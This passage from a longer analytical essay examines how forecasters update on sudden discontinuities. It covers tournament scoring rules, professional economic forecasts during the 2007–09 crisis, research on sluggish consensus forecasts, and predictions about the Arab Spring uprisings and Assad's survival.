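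When one piece of evidence is decisive, forecasters should make the full revision in one step. If a government announces that it will default tomorrow, a forecaster who spreads the revision over nine days makes each day's change predictable from the last, the inefficiency Nordhaus found in economic forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, such as in sports or in drug trials that release a few very informative results.

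The safer lesson for someone watching for a discontinuity is to check often and let the evidence determine the size of each update. Superforecasters have since had to forecast much larger changes than most tournament questions involved, during the COVID-19 pandemic and with recent AI progress.

Nassim Taleb and co-authors have criticised superforecasting research for using sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the research never had this purpose, and that improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk need not conflict. This answers the charge that the research misrepresented what it could do, but it also means that a good tournament record is limited evidence of skill at spotting rare catastrophes.

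### What the score rewards

The scoring system also gives forecasters little reason to look for rare changes. Suppose a 100-day question asks whether a country will default. On day 40 it becomes clear that the country will default. One forecaster immediately moves from 5% to 95%, and another does the same two weeks later. The country defaults on day 100.

For each of those 14 days, the slower forecaster's squared error is 0.9025 instead of 0.0025, a difference of 0.90. Over 100 days, the delay raises the average squared error by 0.90 × 14/100, or 0.126. That is 0.252 on the tournament's doubled scale, which is a lot for one question.

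If this was the only such surprise among 100 questions, however, the delay adds 0.0025 to the forecaster's overall score. The difference between forecasters who updated at an average rate and those who updated one standard deviation more often was about 0.03, twelve times as much. A forecaster who wants to climb the leaderboard would therefore do better to spend the time on ordinary questions.

The score also doesn't measure the real-world consequences of a delay. An outbreak that doubles every week quadruples in two weeks, but a forecaster who is two weeks late in updating on it receives the same penalty as one who is two weeks late on a cabinet reshuffle.

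Under squared-error scoring, the incentive to update is weakest when early detection would be most useful. If the evidence supports a probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the report adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected squared error. Staying at 1% when the evidence supports 5% adds 0.0016, the same as reporting 50% when the evidence supports 54%, even though the first mistake misses a fivefold rise in the risk. A logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, would penalise the first mistake about 13 times as heavily as the second. Mellers and colleagues found that training and teamwork still improved accuracy under such a score, but Atanasov and colleagues tested update size only with squared error.

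Under either score, forecasters still get the best expected result by reporting what they believe. A false alarm in which someone stays at 95% instead of 5% for two weeks carries the same 0.126 penalty as the late response. But the work of watching unlikely events improves a forecaster's score very little.

Atanasov and colleagues also compared each person's score with those of others on the same question, to account for the question's difficulty. Their study can identify the better updaters in a group, but it can't show whether the group was fast enough, because nobody's relative score suffers if everybody notices a change two weeks late.

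Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, argue that tournament scores neglect timing. They propose weighting errors more heavily near the outcome, when more information should be available, and applying the maximum penalty for days without a forecast. These rules would encourage people to start forecasting early, but would do less to reward them for detecting a change early. On a 100-day question, a forecaster who moved from 5% to 95% two weeks late would worsen their score by about 0.18 if the delay fell in the last two weeks, but by only 0.05 if it fell in the first two. A tournament meant to reward early warning would have to score the rare questions that involve a discontinuity separately, and count both detection delays and false alarms.

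## Economic forecasters in the crisis of 2007 to 2009

Few tournament questions involved a sudden break, but economists who publish growth and unemployment forecasts every few months went through one in 2008, and their dated forecasts are a record of it. US house prices were falling, mortgage losses had been spreading through the financial system since 2007, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Great Recession was the most severe in the United States since the Second World War.

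The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, collects predictions from 40 to 50 economists each quarter. *The Wall Street Journal* polled 50 to 60 business economists every month, and *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession* (Stekler and Talwar, 2011) analyses their answers. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also write forecasts for the committee that sets interest rates. Some work for the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington and others for its New York branch, the New York Fed. Most of the quarterly forecasts below are annual rates of inflation-adjusted growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces.

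### Alarm in spring, calm in summer

In November 2007 the *Journal*'s economists put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 33.5% on average. The recession started in December, but the average forecast did not pass 50% until about three months later, in March 2008, when it reached 64.5%. It rose to 70.9% in April.

Other forecasters were nearly as worried. According to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*, forecasters in the February 2008 Survey of Professional Forecasters cut their estimate of first-quarter growth from 2.2% to 0.7% and put the chance that the economy was already shrinking at 47%. In March the Board's staff expected output to fall in the first half of the year. In April, 30 of the *Journal*'s economists predicted that GDP would fall that quarter.

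The forecasters then became less pessimistic. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008), a confidential briefing dated 12 September, puts second-quarter growth at 3.3%, well above what the bank's staff had expected earlier in the year. By September only three of the *Journal*'s economists predicted a fall in GDP for the current quarter, and the group's average probability of a recession was down to 60.2%. Between August and September the Board's staff raised their forecast of growth over 2008 from 1.2% to 1.5%.

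Much of this reassurance came from bad data. In September 2008 the official figures showed growth of 0.9% in the first quarter and 3.3% in the second, and it was sensible for economists to become less worried on seeing the second figure. By 2011 the figures had been revised to −0.7% and 0.6%. Forecasters had thought the economy grew at about 2% in the first half of the year, when it had hardly grown at all. The third-quarter figure was revised by even more, from −0.5% three months after the quarter ended to −4.0% later.

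Data on jobs gave a more accurate picture. Employers had cut jobs every month since December 2007, and unemployment had reached 6.1% in August. The New York Fed's staff noticed that unemployment was rising about as fast as it does in recessions. But they noted that losses of about 75,000 jobs a month were smaller than usual for a recession, and attributed part of the rise in unemployment to more people looking for work. At least some forecasters gave too much weight to the reassuring evidence.

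### The meeting of 16 September 2008

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee met the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. Dave Stockton, the Board's top forecaster, said, "I don't think we've seen a significant change in the basic outlook," as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014). He still expected growth to pick up very gradually over the next year.

The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008) include draft announcements for a cut in interest rates, no change and a rise. The committee left its main rate at 2% and described weak growth and high inflation as significant concerns. In its briefing, the New York Fed had also recommended no change, and expected the rate to reach 3% by the end of 2009 if the risk of a severe recession receded. Instead, the committee lowered the rate to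 almost zero in December 2008.

Stockton's remark looks terrible in hindsight, but he made it only one day after the bankruptcy. The forecasts for the meeting had been prepared before then, and no data on jobs or spending could yet reflect the event. Traders had not expected a collapse either. On 12 September the S&P 500 share index was at the same level as just before the committee's August meeting, and option prices implied only a 15% chance of a rate cut on the 16th. Forecasts from the next few months are a fairer test of how forecasters updated.

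The table shows successive forecasts of growth in the last quarter of 2008. The November figure for the Survey of Professional Forecasters comes from The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*.

| Forecast made | Survey of Professional Forecasters | *Wall Street Journal* economists |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| March | no survey | 2.0% |
| May | 1.8% | – |
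| August | 0.7% | – |
| September, before Lehman failed | no survey | 0.6% |
| October | no survey | −1.2% |
| November | −2.9% | −3.0% |
| December | no survey | −4.3% |
| Official figure three months after the quarter | −6.3% | −6.3% |

The *Journal*'s economists recognised the recession quickly once Lehman failed. Their average probability of a recession rose from 60.2% to 89.3% in one month, multiplying the odds by about 5.5. But they were slow to see how deep it would be. They cut their growth forecast by 1.8, 1.8 and 1.3 percentage points in successive months, and in December it was still two points too high. Repeated cuts like these are a reason to suspect underreaction, though some of them responded to new bad news.

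Unemployment forecasts moved the same way. The next table gives predictions for the last quarter of 2009. The December figure comes from staff papers discussed in Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic*, and the last figure comes from the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009).

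| Forecast made | Forecaster | Unemployment at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Board staff | 5.9% |
| September 2008 | Board staff | 6.2% |
| November 2008 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 7.7% |
| December 2008 | Board staff | 8.2% |
| February 2009 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 8.9% |
| Outcome | | about 10% |

The committee's own members revised their forecasts just as sharply. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* gives the range of their unemployment forecasts for the same quarter as 5.2% to 6.1% in June 2008 and 6.6% to 8.0% in October. Even the lowest forecast in October was above the highest in June, and actual unemployment was still well above the October range.

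By February 2009 forecasters had largely caught up on growth, but they were too pessimistic about later quarters. Respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted growth of −5.2% for the first quarter of 2009, close to the −5.5% that official figures showed three months after the quarter ended. They predicted −1.8% for the second quarter and 1.0% for the third, but the official figures after the same interval were about −0.5% and 2.2%. The same forecasters underestimated unemployment.

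### What the New York Fed got wrong

Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, reviewed the forecasts of the New York Fed's staff. In October 2007 the staff predicted economic growth of 2.6% over 2008. Forecasters' errors from 1986 to 2006 implied about a 70% chance that actual growth would be within 1.3 percentage points of that prediction. Actual growth was −3.3%, 5.9 points below the forecast. Part of the gap appeared only later, when revisions lowered the official figure from mildly negative to −3.3%.

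Unemployment figures are hardly revised, so they give a cleaner test. The staff's April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 percentage points too low, or more than six million people. The usual error was 0.7 points. If forecast errors followed a bell curve based on the calm years, an error this large would be six standard deviations and have a probability of roughly one in a billion.

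A forecaster who took that curve literally would have updated too late. If they started from a probability of one in a billion, and each week saw a sign that was three times as likely if disaster was underway as if it was not, they would need 19 weeks to reach even odds, compared with five weeks for a forecaster who started from 1%.

The New York Fed's staff thought the risks were large by the standards of the calm years before the crisis and mostly on the downside, but until autumn 2008 they gave less than a 15% chance to a recession as deep as the one that occurred. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. That comparison raised the probability to about 50%. The staff had much of the relevant evidence, but they were comparing it with mild American recessions.

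Potter lists three main failures. The staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, had paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage lending, and had underestimated how much banks and the wider economy could weaken each other. Complacency contributed to all three after two decades of stability, which economists call the Great Moderation. Ng and Tambalotti (2012) also tried to measure how far that calm period made the recession look nearly impossible, in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*.

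The first two failures and much of the complacency predate the crisis, so the staff entered it with a bad starting probability. The third failure is closer to slow updating, because the staff understood the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007 but did not fully connect it to jobs and output until 2008.

Potter also acknowledges that sceptics of the Great Moderation, such as the economist Nouriel Roubini, judged the danger better than most professional forecasters. That counts in their favour, but one crisis is not enough evidence to judge how often the same people would raise false alarms.

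### A recession dated a year late

The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, keeps the accepted list of US recessions. Its committee announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) explains why the committee did not identify the recession sooner. Employment had peaked in December 2007 and fallen every month since, but the output data were less clear. Statisticians estimate output from both spending and income, and the two estimates should match. The spending estimate was higher in the second quarter of 2008 than before the recession, while the income estimate had peaked in the third quarter of 2007. The committee also had to wait until the decline was large enough to count as a recession.

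The committee took a year to date the start of the recession. It had good reason to wait, because its job is to choose a month it will not have to change. Forecasters had thought a recession likely since March 2008 and had been nearly certain since October, so the delay does not measure how long economists took to notice, although critics sometimes treat it that way. Forecasters were less sure when the recession had started. In November, respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters put the beginning in April 2008, four months too late.

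### Recessions in 63 countries

The United States in 2008 is one famous case, chosen because it went badly. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, including 153 years in which a country's output fell and 1,153 in which it did not. The paper counts a recession as missed if the consensus forecast was for positive growth. The last column of the table below is calculated from the paper's counts.

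| Forecast made | Recessions missed, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 | Share of recession forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 62% |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 56% |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 27 | 24% |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 33 | 22% |

By the middle of the year before a recession, forecasters were usually already lowering their forecasts, but not by enough. On average, the consensus forecast was 4.8 points too high in October of the year before the recession, 2.0 points too high the following April and 0.4 points too high by October of the recession year.

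Failing to forecast a recession a year ahead is not necessarily a mistake. Economies were in recession only about 12% of the time. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 3% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3% should forecast growth of 1.2%. If the recession comes, that forecast counts as a miss, even though the forecaster allowed for more than twice the usual risk of recession. More than half of the few recession forecasts made a year ahead were wrong.

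The 35 recessions that forecasters still missed in October are harder to excuse, because three-quarters of the year was over. They missed some because data arrived late or were later revised, and in others output fell by only a fraction of a percent. Many of the false alarms were also small errors, with growth forecast to be just below zero and turning out just above it.

Forty of the 153 recessions occurred in 2009 as part of the same global crisis, so the 153 are not all independent tests. The 2009 recessions were also unusually easy to forecast by April, months after Lehman's failure. In April of the recession year, forecasters still missed 45 of the 70 recessions before 2008, compared with 24 of the 83 from 2008 on.

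An and colleagues found that forecasters underestimated booms as well as recessions, and that their growth forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of a boom year. The researchers lean towards lack of information as the explanation, because fear of embarrassment could make forecasters reluctant to predict a recession, but predicting strong growth is presumably less embarrassing. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were almost identical to private ones, so being an official body brought no obvious advantage or handicap.

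### Measuring how much news a consensus absorbs

*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) estimates how slowly a consensus forecast updates by comparing each change in the average forecast with the error that remains afterwards. Researchers can use this method even when they don't know what news the forecasters received.

Suppose the consensus forecast for unemployment is 6%, and news arrives that would lead a fully informed forecaster to predict 8%. Let *G* be the share of the news that the consensus reflects immediately. If *G* is one half, the consensus rises to 7%, which will on average be 1 point too low. If *G* is one quarter, it rises to only 6.5%, which will on average be 1.5 points too low.

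More generally, if the news is worth *N* points, the consensus moves by *G* × *N* and leaves (1 − *G*) × *N* still to come. Dividing the second by the first gives:

forecast error = ((1 − *G*) / *G*) × latest revision + unpredictable surprises

Here the error is the outcome minus the forecast. A regression fits a straight line through many pairs of revisions and errors, and the line's slope estimates (1 − *G*) / *G*, where *G* is the share of the news that forecasters absorb at once. The slope is zero if they absorb all of it, 1 if they absorb half, and 3 if they absorb a quarter.

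The same formula fits two accounts of what forecasters do. In one, only a fraction *G* of them update each quarter, and those who do learn everything. In the other, they all update, but give the news only a share *G* of its full weight because their information is noisy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasts adjusted more slowly for some economic variables than for others, which fits the noisy-information account better.

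Using inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969 to 2010, they estimated that forecasters gave news less than half its full weight. In the first account, the average forecaster would update every six to seven months, which corresponds to a *G* of 0.43 to 0.5 per quarter and a slope of 1 to 1.3. At that rate, the consensus forecast reflects about 70% of news within two quarters and about 90% within a year. Forecasts of other variables and for 12 industrialised countries gave similar results.

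A slope of 1 gives a rule of thumb that the consensus still has as far to move as it has just moved. In November 2008 the Survey of Professional Forecasters cut its growth forecast for that quarter by 3.6 points, from 0.7% to −2.9%. The rule would have given −6.5%, and the official figure published three months after the quarter was −6.3%. In February 2009 the survey raised its unemployment forecast for the end of the year from 7.7% to 8.9%. The rule would have given 10.1%, which was also almost exactly right.

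But the same February survey cut its growth forecast for the first quarter from −1.1% to −5.2%. The rule would have predicted −9.3%, whereas the official figure three months after the quarter was −5.5%. The slope is an average over four decades, so someone who applied it mechanically would sometimes have overreacted badly.

### Why individuals can overreact when the consensus doesn't

The consensus forecast can update too slowly even when individual forecasters don't. When Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran this kind of regression on individual forecasters, the slope was typically negative, meaning that people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far.

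Averaging can produce this result when forecasters have different information. Suppose all forecasters initially expect 6% unemployment, but the true figure will be 8%. Each sees a different clue to it, such as hiring in one industry or lending at one bank. The clues are unreliable enough that each forecaster should move only a quarter of the way from 6% towards the figure their clue suggests. Instead, they overreact and move 40% of the way.

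Someone whose clue points to 8% should forecast 6.5% but overreacts and forecasts 6.8%. Others have clues pointing to 5% or 11% and overreact by the same proportion. Across many forecasters the noise cancels out, so the average clue is 8% and the average forecast is 6.8%. Anyone who saw all the clues would know that unemployment was heading for 8%. Although every individual moved too far, the consensus has moved only 40% of the way from 6% to 8%, and its regression slope is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

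The practical remedy is for forecasters to share their evidence. Each forecaster needs to be cautious because their own evidence is noisy. If they share only their forecasts, averaging them cancels out the noise but keeps the caution. Telling each forecaster to react more strongly would bring the average closer to 8% but make the individual forecasts worse.

Researchers disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact or underreact. Jeffrey Fuhrer's *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence* (2018) also used individual survey answers and found that forecasters underreacted, revising too slowly and moving towards the previous survey's typical forecast. The evidence that the consensus forecast adjusts slowly is much stronger than the evidence for any general claim about whether individual forecasters overreact.

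### Forecasters who wait to announce a change

All these tests assume that people publish what they believe. Baley and Turén (*Lumpy Forecasts*, 2024) question that assumption using a Bloomberg survey of US inflation forecasts, in which participants can see one another's latest numbers at any time.

From 2010 to 2019, only about 43% of forecasts changed in a given month, and the average change was a quarter of a percentage point. Forecasters revised less often as the end of the year approached, even though a new inflation figure came out every month. A forecast that had just been revised had about a 50% chance of being revised again the next month, but for forecasts that had stood for more than six months the chance was below 30%.

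Baley and Turén explain this with a model in which forecasters want to be accurate, dislike being far from the consensus and face a fixed penalty, perhaps damage to their reputation, each time they revise their forecast. In a simplified version, a forecaster might publish a revision only when their belief is at least 0.25 points away from their last published forecast. If their belief rises by 0.1 points a month, they publish no revision for two months and then raise the forecast by 0.3 points in the third. An observer who saw only the published forecasts would think the forecaster had suddenly changed their mind in the third month, when their belief had been rising steadily.

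The forecasters in the model process information correctly, but, like real forecasters, they appear from their published numbers to overreact to private information and underreact to the consensus. So the negative slope for individuals might come from how people publish forecasts rather than how they think. This evidence is indirect, since Baley and Turén did not observe anyone's private beliefs. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found sluggishness among consumers and in inflation expectations inferred from financial markets. Professional reputation can't explain those results, so delayed announcements are unlikely to fully explain the sluggishness.

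### Updating speeds up in a crisis

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that US forecasters absorbed news substantially faster after a few quarters of recession, then gradually slowed again. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose importance was obvious to everyone, forecasts showed no important sluggishness. This suggests that slow updating isn't caused by a fixed limit of the human mind, which should make people about equally slow in calm and turbulent periods.

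An and colleagues tested whether one forecast revision predicts the next. Across all countries, a 1-point revision between October and April tended to be followed by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October in ordinary years, but only 0.09 points in recession years. The second figure is consistent with fully efficient updating but too imprecise to establish it. Their model also includes a separate extra cut of about 1.6 points in recession years, and the researchers could identify those years only afterwards. These results are stronger evidence that forecasters sped up in recessions than that they updated fast enough.

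Baley and Turén likewise found more frequent revisions, along with much larger errors, in 2008–09 and in the pandemic years of 2020–21. Their model suggests that forecasters can revise more often without realising that anything fundamental has changed. In the simplified example, a forecaster whose belief moves by half a point a month crosses the 0.25-point threshold each time, and so revises every month under the same rule as before. When Baley and Turén simulated a rise in inflation volatility, the results matched the real forecasts better if the simulated forecasters had no information about the rise.

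Forecasters may therefore update most slowly just when a crisis begins. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that US forecasters were most responsive around 1983–84, after a decade of economic turmoil, and became steadily less responsive during the calm that followed. In a recession, they took a few quarters to speed up. In the recession that began in December 2007, that delay would have lasted until the autumn of 2008, when Lehman had already failed.

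## The Arab Spring and the fall of Kabul

During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010, forecasters had to judge how secure a government was largely from the behaviour of crowds and armies. Economists in 2008 had regular, if flawed, figures on jobs and output, but nobody has reliable statistics on how many people would join a revolution, because people who live under a dictator have good reason to hide their opinions.

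### From Tunis to Cairo

On 17 December 2010, the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire after police confiscated his goods. Protests spread from the poor interior to the capital, and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, president since 1987, left for Saudi Arabia on 14 January 2011.

Hardly anyone had expected the Arab uprisings. Observers had thought most Arab states more stable than other developing countries, according to the World Bank economist Elena Ianchovichina, quoted by Democracy Digest. The rating agency Moody's lowered Tunisia's credit rating on 19 January, five days after Ben Ali left, although credit ratings measure the risk of default, not revolution.

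Many commentators then argued that Egypt would not follow Tunisia. University of Toronto Faculty of Law's *Systemic Fallacy* lists their reasons: Egypt was much larger, its people were less educated and too passive, its security services were tougher, and its army would rescue the government in a crisis. On 16 January the Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt published *Why the Tunisian Revolution Won't Spread*. His main argument was that revolutions rarely set off others. This base rate was a reasonable place to start two days after Ben Ali left.

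Large protests began in Egypt on 25 January. The same day, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the government of Hosni Mubarak, president for three decades, was stable (Reuters, *US urges restraint in Egypt, says government stable*, 2011). Tens of thousands of people had marched, but the police still controlled the streets.

In seven days, American officials went from calling the Egyptian government "stable" to asking for a transition. On 28 January 2011, protesters fought the police in several cities, the government cut off the internet, and the army moved into Cairo. On 30 January, an interviewer asked Secretary of State Clinton whether she had changed her view, and she called the situation "very volatile", according to the U.S. State Department's *Clinton Interview with NBC's Meet the Press on Egypt* (2011). On 1 February, more than a quarter of a million people filled Tahrir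 Square, and President Obama said that an orderly transition "must begin now".

*Mubarak rallies on Intrade* (Barr, 2011) reported that traders on Intrade, an exchange for bets on political events, put the chance that Mubarak would leave by 28 February at 75% on 30 January and 60% the next day. Traders therefore already expected an early exit five days after the first big protest.

The fall from 75% to 60% halved the odds, from 3:1 to 1.5:1. Barr noted that the demonstrations had continued with less bloodshed. But persistent peaceful protests still threaten a dictator, and on 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Traders probably overreacted to one calm day, unless the quoted price came before the announcement.

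Users of Beansight, a small forecasting game, wavered in a similar way. In *Middle East and North Africa protests predicted on Beansight*, Guillaume Wolf (2011) describes how their estimate of the probability that Mubarak would have to quit reached almost 100% on 4 February and then slipped as he stayed on. The question had no deadline, so another week in office should have made little difference. After Mubarak resigned on 11 February, users took two more days to update their votes. They must have known about the resignation, which was front-page news, so the delay reflects how often they visited the site rather than how fast they changed their minds.

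On 10 February Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told Congress there was a strong likelihood that Mubarak would step down that evening. Mubarak went on television and refused, then resigned the next day. Panetta's forecast counts as a false alarm if graded by its deadline.

Judged by these dates, outsiders missed the start of the uprising but caught up within about a week. A week was still a large part of the 17 days between the first big protest and Mubarak's fall.

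### How one person can start a revolution

The economist Timur Kuran had explained why revolutions surprise people long before the Arab Spring, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) and in *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on Eastern Europe. Political scientists were citing this work during the uprisings, as Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* noted on 28 January 2011.

In Kuran's account, people who dislike their government hide how they feel while the opposition looks weak. Pretending to support the government is unpleasant, but protesting alone is dangerous. The danger shrinks as the crowd grows, so each person has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before that person will join.

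Helbing, in *Mentos Regimes*, restates Kuran's example of a society of ten people with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does. Nobody will join until two people are protesting, so this person remains alone. Now suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad encounter with the police, and their threshold drops to 1:

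0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

This person joins the lone protester, and two protesters are enough for the next person to join. Three are enough for the one after that, and so on until nine people are protesting and only the last, who needs ten, stays home.

The day before the bad encounter, an observer would have seen one protester and no sign of trouble. Even a perfect secret poll would have helped little, because the average threshold is 4.7 in the quiet society and 4.6 in the one that has a revolution. A far angrier society might also stay quiet. If one person had a threshold of 0 and the other nine had a threshold of 2, the average would be only 1.8, but the protest would never grow beyond one person.

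Once a crowd starts growing, however, it is strong evidence. Nobody joins the lone protester in the quiet society, so an observer who sees three people protesting can rule that society out, but still can't be certain of a revolution. If the person with a threshold of 4 needed five protesters instead, the crowd would stop growing at four. Governments can also raise people's thresholds by shooting at them. But a crowd that keeps growing has already passed many of the points at which it might have stalled, and other unhappy people can see from its size how many share their opinion. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes this second effect as a chain in which each group that joins reveals information that brings in the next.

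Who joins an uprising also matters. Kuran's 1989 model gives people different weights, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Forecasters should therefore update much more when a few army units change sides than when the same number of people join the marches.

Under the threshold model, forecasters can reasonably miss the start of a revolution, but they have less excuse for reacting slowly once it is underway. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Demonstrations had only just begun, so the mistake is understandable. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador in Petrograd cabled home, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious." His mistake is harder to excuse because the unrest was already underway.

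Kuran reports that the Soviet Union also expected the Shah to survive, even as the demonstrations grew rapidly. The evidence for this is that Moscow kept supporting him until the last few weeks, but governments sometimes stand by an ally they expect to lose. Kuran also deliberately chose revolutions that had surprised everybody, so a forecaster can't use his cases to estimate how often governments survive growing protests.

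### Why the specialists missed it

The political scientist Gregory Gause argued in 2005 that America's authoritarian Arab allies were stable bets. In *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (2011), he called that judgement "spectacularly wrong" and reviewed how other Middle East scholars had come to share it.

Specialists in Arab politics knew that Arab governments were unpopular and had serious economic problems. They had spent years studying why these governments survived anyway, and their explanations depended on assumptions that proved wrong in 2011. Most assumed that an Arab army would never break with its ruler. Armies had carried out many coups in the 1950s and 1960s, but Arab regimes had been so stable since then that scholars had largely lost interest in the military's role in politics.

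Specialists also expected people who had profited from economic reform to defend the governments that introduced it. In Egypt and Tunisia, the new tycoons fled or were jailed, while some members of the upper middle class helped lead the revolts. Many scholars thought a shared Arab identity no longer had much political force. Iran's 2009 protests had inspired no Arab imitators, but within weeks of Ben Ali's fall people were protesting across the Arab world.

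These were mostly errors in the starting probability, like the New York Fed's before the financial crisis, and the specialists made them years before any crowds gathered.

Gause's review set off a long argument. Howard and Walters (2014), in *Explaining the Unexpected*, compared the scholarship on Eastern Europe in 1989 with that on the Arab world in 2011, and argued that fashions in the discipline had left scholars badly prepared to explain either. Ellen Lust's *Response to Howard and Walters* (2014) argued that scholars had never called the breakdown of these regimes impossible and had only tried to explain why they lasted. A second response argued that explaining and predicting are different tasks, and that nobody will ever eliminate surprise from politics.

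Lust's defence is fair but hard to check, because "not impossible" could mean a 1% or a 30% chance, and the specialists seldom published numbers.

Marc Lynch, another political scientist, offered a more specific account in *Explaining the Arab uprisings* (2014). Scholars of Egypt could hardly have missed the strikes and protests of the 2000s, but they overestimated the government's ability to withstand them. Lynch suggests that this came from an earlier mistake. During the 1990s and early 2000s, scholars had written a great deal about Arab transitions to democracy that never happened, and critics had mocked them for it. If Lynch is right, these false alarms made scholars slower to believe in a real upheaval.

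Forecasters on 13 January 2011 may also have been less wrong than they look. Anne Wolf's *How Erroneous Beliefs Trigger Authoritarian Collapse* (2024) reconstructs Ben Ali's last day in Tunisia from recorded phone calls, interviews and written testimony. While Ben Ali was at the airport on 14 January, a security official defected, wrongly believing that the president was fleeing. Ben Ali then joined family members on a plane to Saudi Arabia, expecting to return soon. Tunisians thought he had fled, and the regime collapsed.

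On this account, Ben Ali could easily still have been president the next morning. He might have fallen a week later anyway, since the protests had reached the capital, but a forecaster who gave him a fair chance of surviving was not obviously mistaken. Anne Wolf also finds that the Tunisian army supported Ben Ali to the end. Gause, writing within months of the events, had used the army's supposed change of sides as evidence for a new theory of when armies defect, so the specialists' correction to their old view included a new error.

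### Expecting Assad to fall

After Tunis and Cairo, many people made the opposite mistake. Weyland (2012), in *The Arab Spring*, argues that people across the region rashly read too much into a single success, Ben Ali's fall, overestimated how closely their own country resembled Tunisia, and began protests where the odds were much worse. Weyland found the same pattern in Europe's revolutions of 1848. Because Arab societies were repressed and weakly organised, ordinary people had few experienced leaders whose judgement they could follow.

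*Learning and the diffusion of regime contention in the Arab Spring* (Bamert, Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2015) derives a testable prediction from this. If protesters relied on such mental shortcuts, they should have copied successful uprisings quickly, after only a superficial look at their outcomes.

However, joining a protest differs from making a forecast, because someone may march for a cause they expect to lose. Optimistic beliefs can also become partly true because people act on them. In Kuran's example, a person who wrongly thinks that two people are already protesting joins when there is only one, which starts the same revolution that a real change in their threshold would have started.

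By 11 February 2011, large uprisings had brought down two presidents, and a forecaster impressed by this could easily have overestimated how many other rulers would fall. Protesters also challenged the rulers of Libya, Yemen, Syria, Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan, Morocco and Oman. Of those eight, only Muammar al-Qaddafi in Libya and Ali Abdullah Saleh in Yemen lost power within about a year, and Qaddafi fell only after a civil war in which NATO aircraft bombed his forces.

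Protests spread through Syria in March 2011, and the army killed large numbers of people. By December Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, was predicting that President Bashar al-Assad would fall within weeks. Frederic Hof, a US State Department official, told Congress the same month that the regime was a "dead man walking", but gave no date. In January 2012 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Assad would eventually fall but that it might take a long time. Assad remained in power until 8 December 2024.

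Clapper's version was nearly impossible to get wrong, but Barak's was off by about 13 years, and the evidence against it was already public. Gause had pointed out in 2011 that armies were standing by their rulers in countries where the regime and its officers came from the same minority. Members of Assad's family commanded important units, and many officers were Alawites, like the Assads. Gause wrote that Assad would probably keep power if those officers stayed loyal. Insight Turkey's *Unrest in the Arab World*, an essay from the first months of the uprisings, also reports that scholars generally expected Syria and Libya not to see the fairly smooth change of leader that Tunisia and Egypt had.

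The specialists who had missed the start of the Arab Spring were better than many politicians at judging where it would stop. Forecasting what would happen in Syria required knowledge of how dictators survive, which these specialists had, even though it had misled them about Tunisia and Egypt.

The optimists also overlooked that governments could learn. Lynch (2016), in *How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests*, describes both regimes and protesters drawing lessons from events in other countries. Other rulers in the region learned from Mubarak's fall what to avoid. Each success for the protesters may have lowered the chance that the next uprising would succeed in the same way, which would make the first few cases a poor base rate for the later ones.

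By the end of 2011, three Arab rulers had fallen, Saleh had agreed to leave, and Syrian soldiers were deserting. A forecaster could reasonably have given Assad a 40% chance of losing power within a year, and his survival would not have proved them wrong. The mistake was to be confident that he would fall, especially within weeks. Tournament forecasters, who had to put numbers and deadlines on such questions, scored well by lowering their estimates a little for every week he survived.

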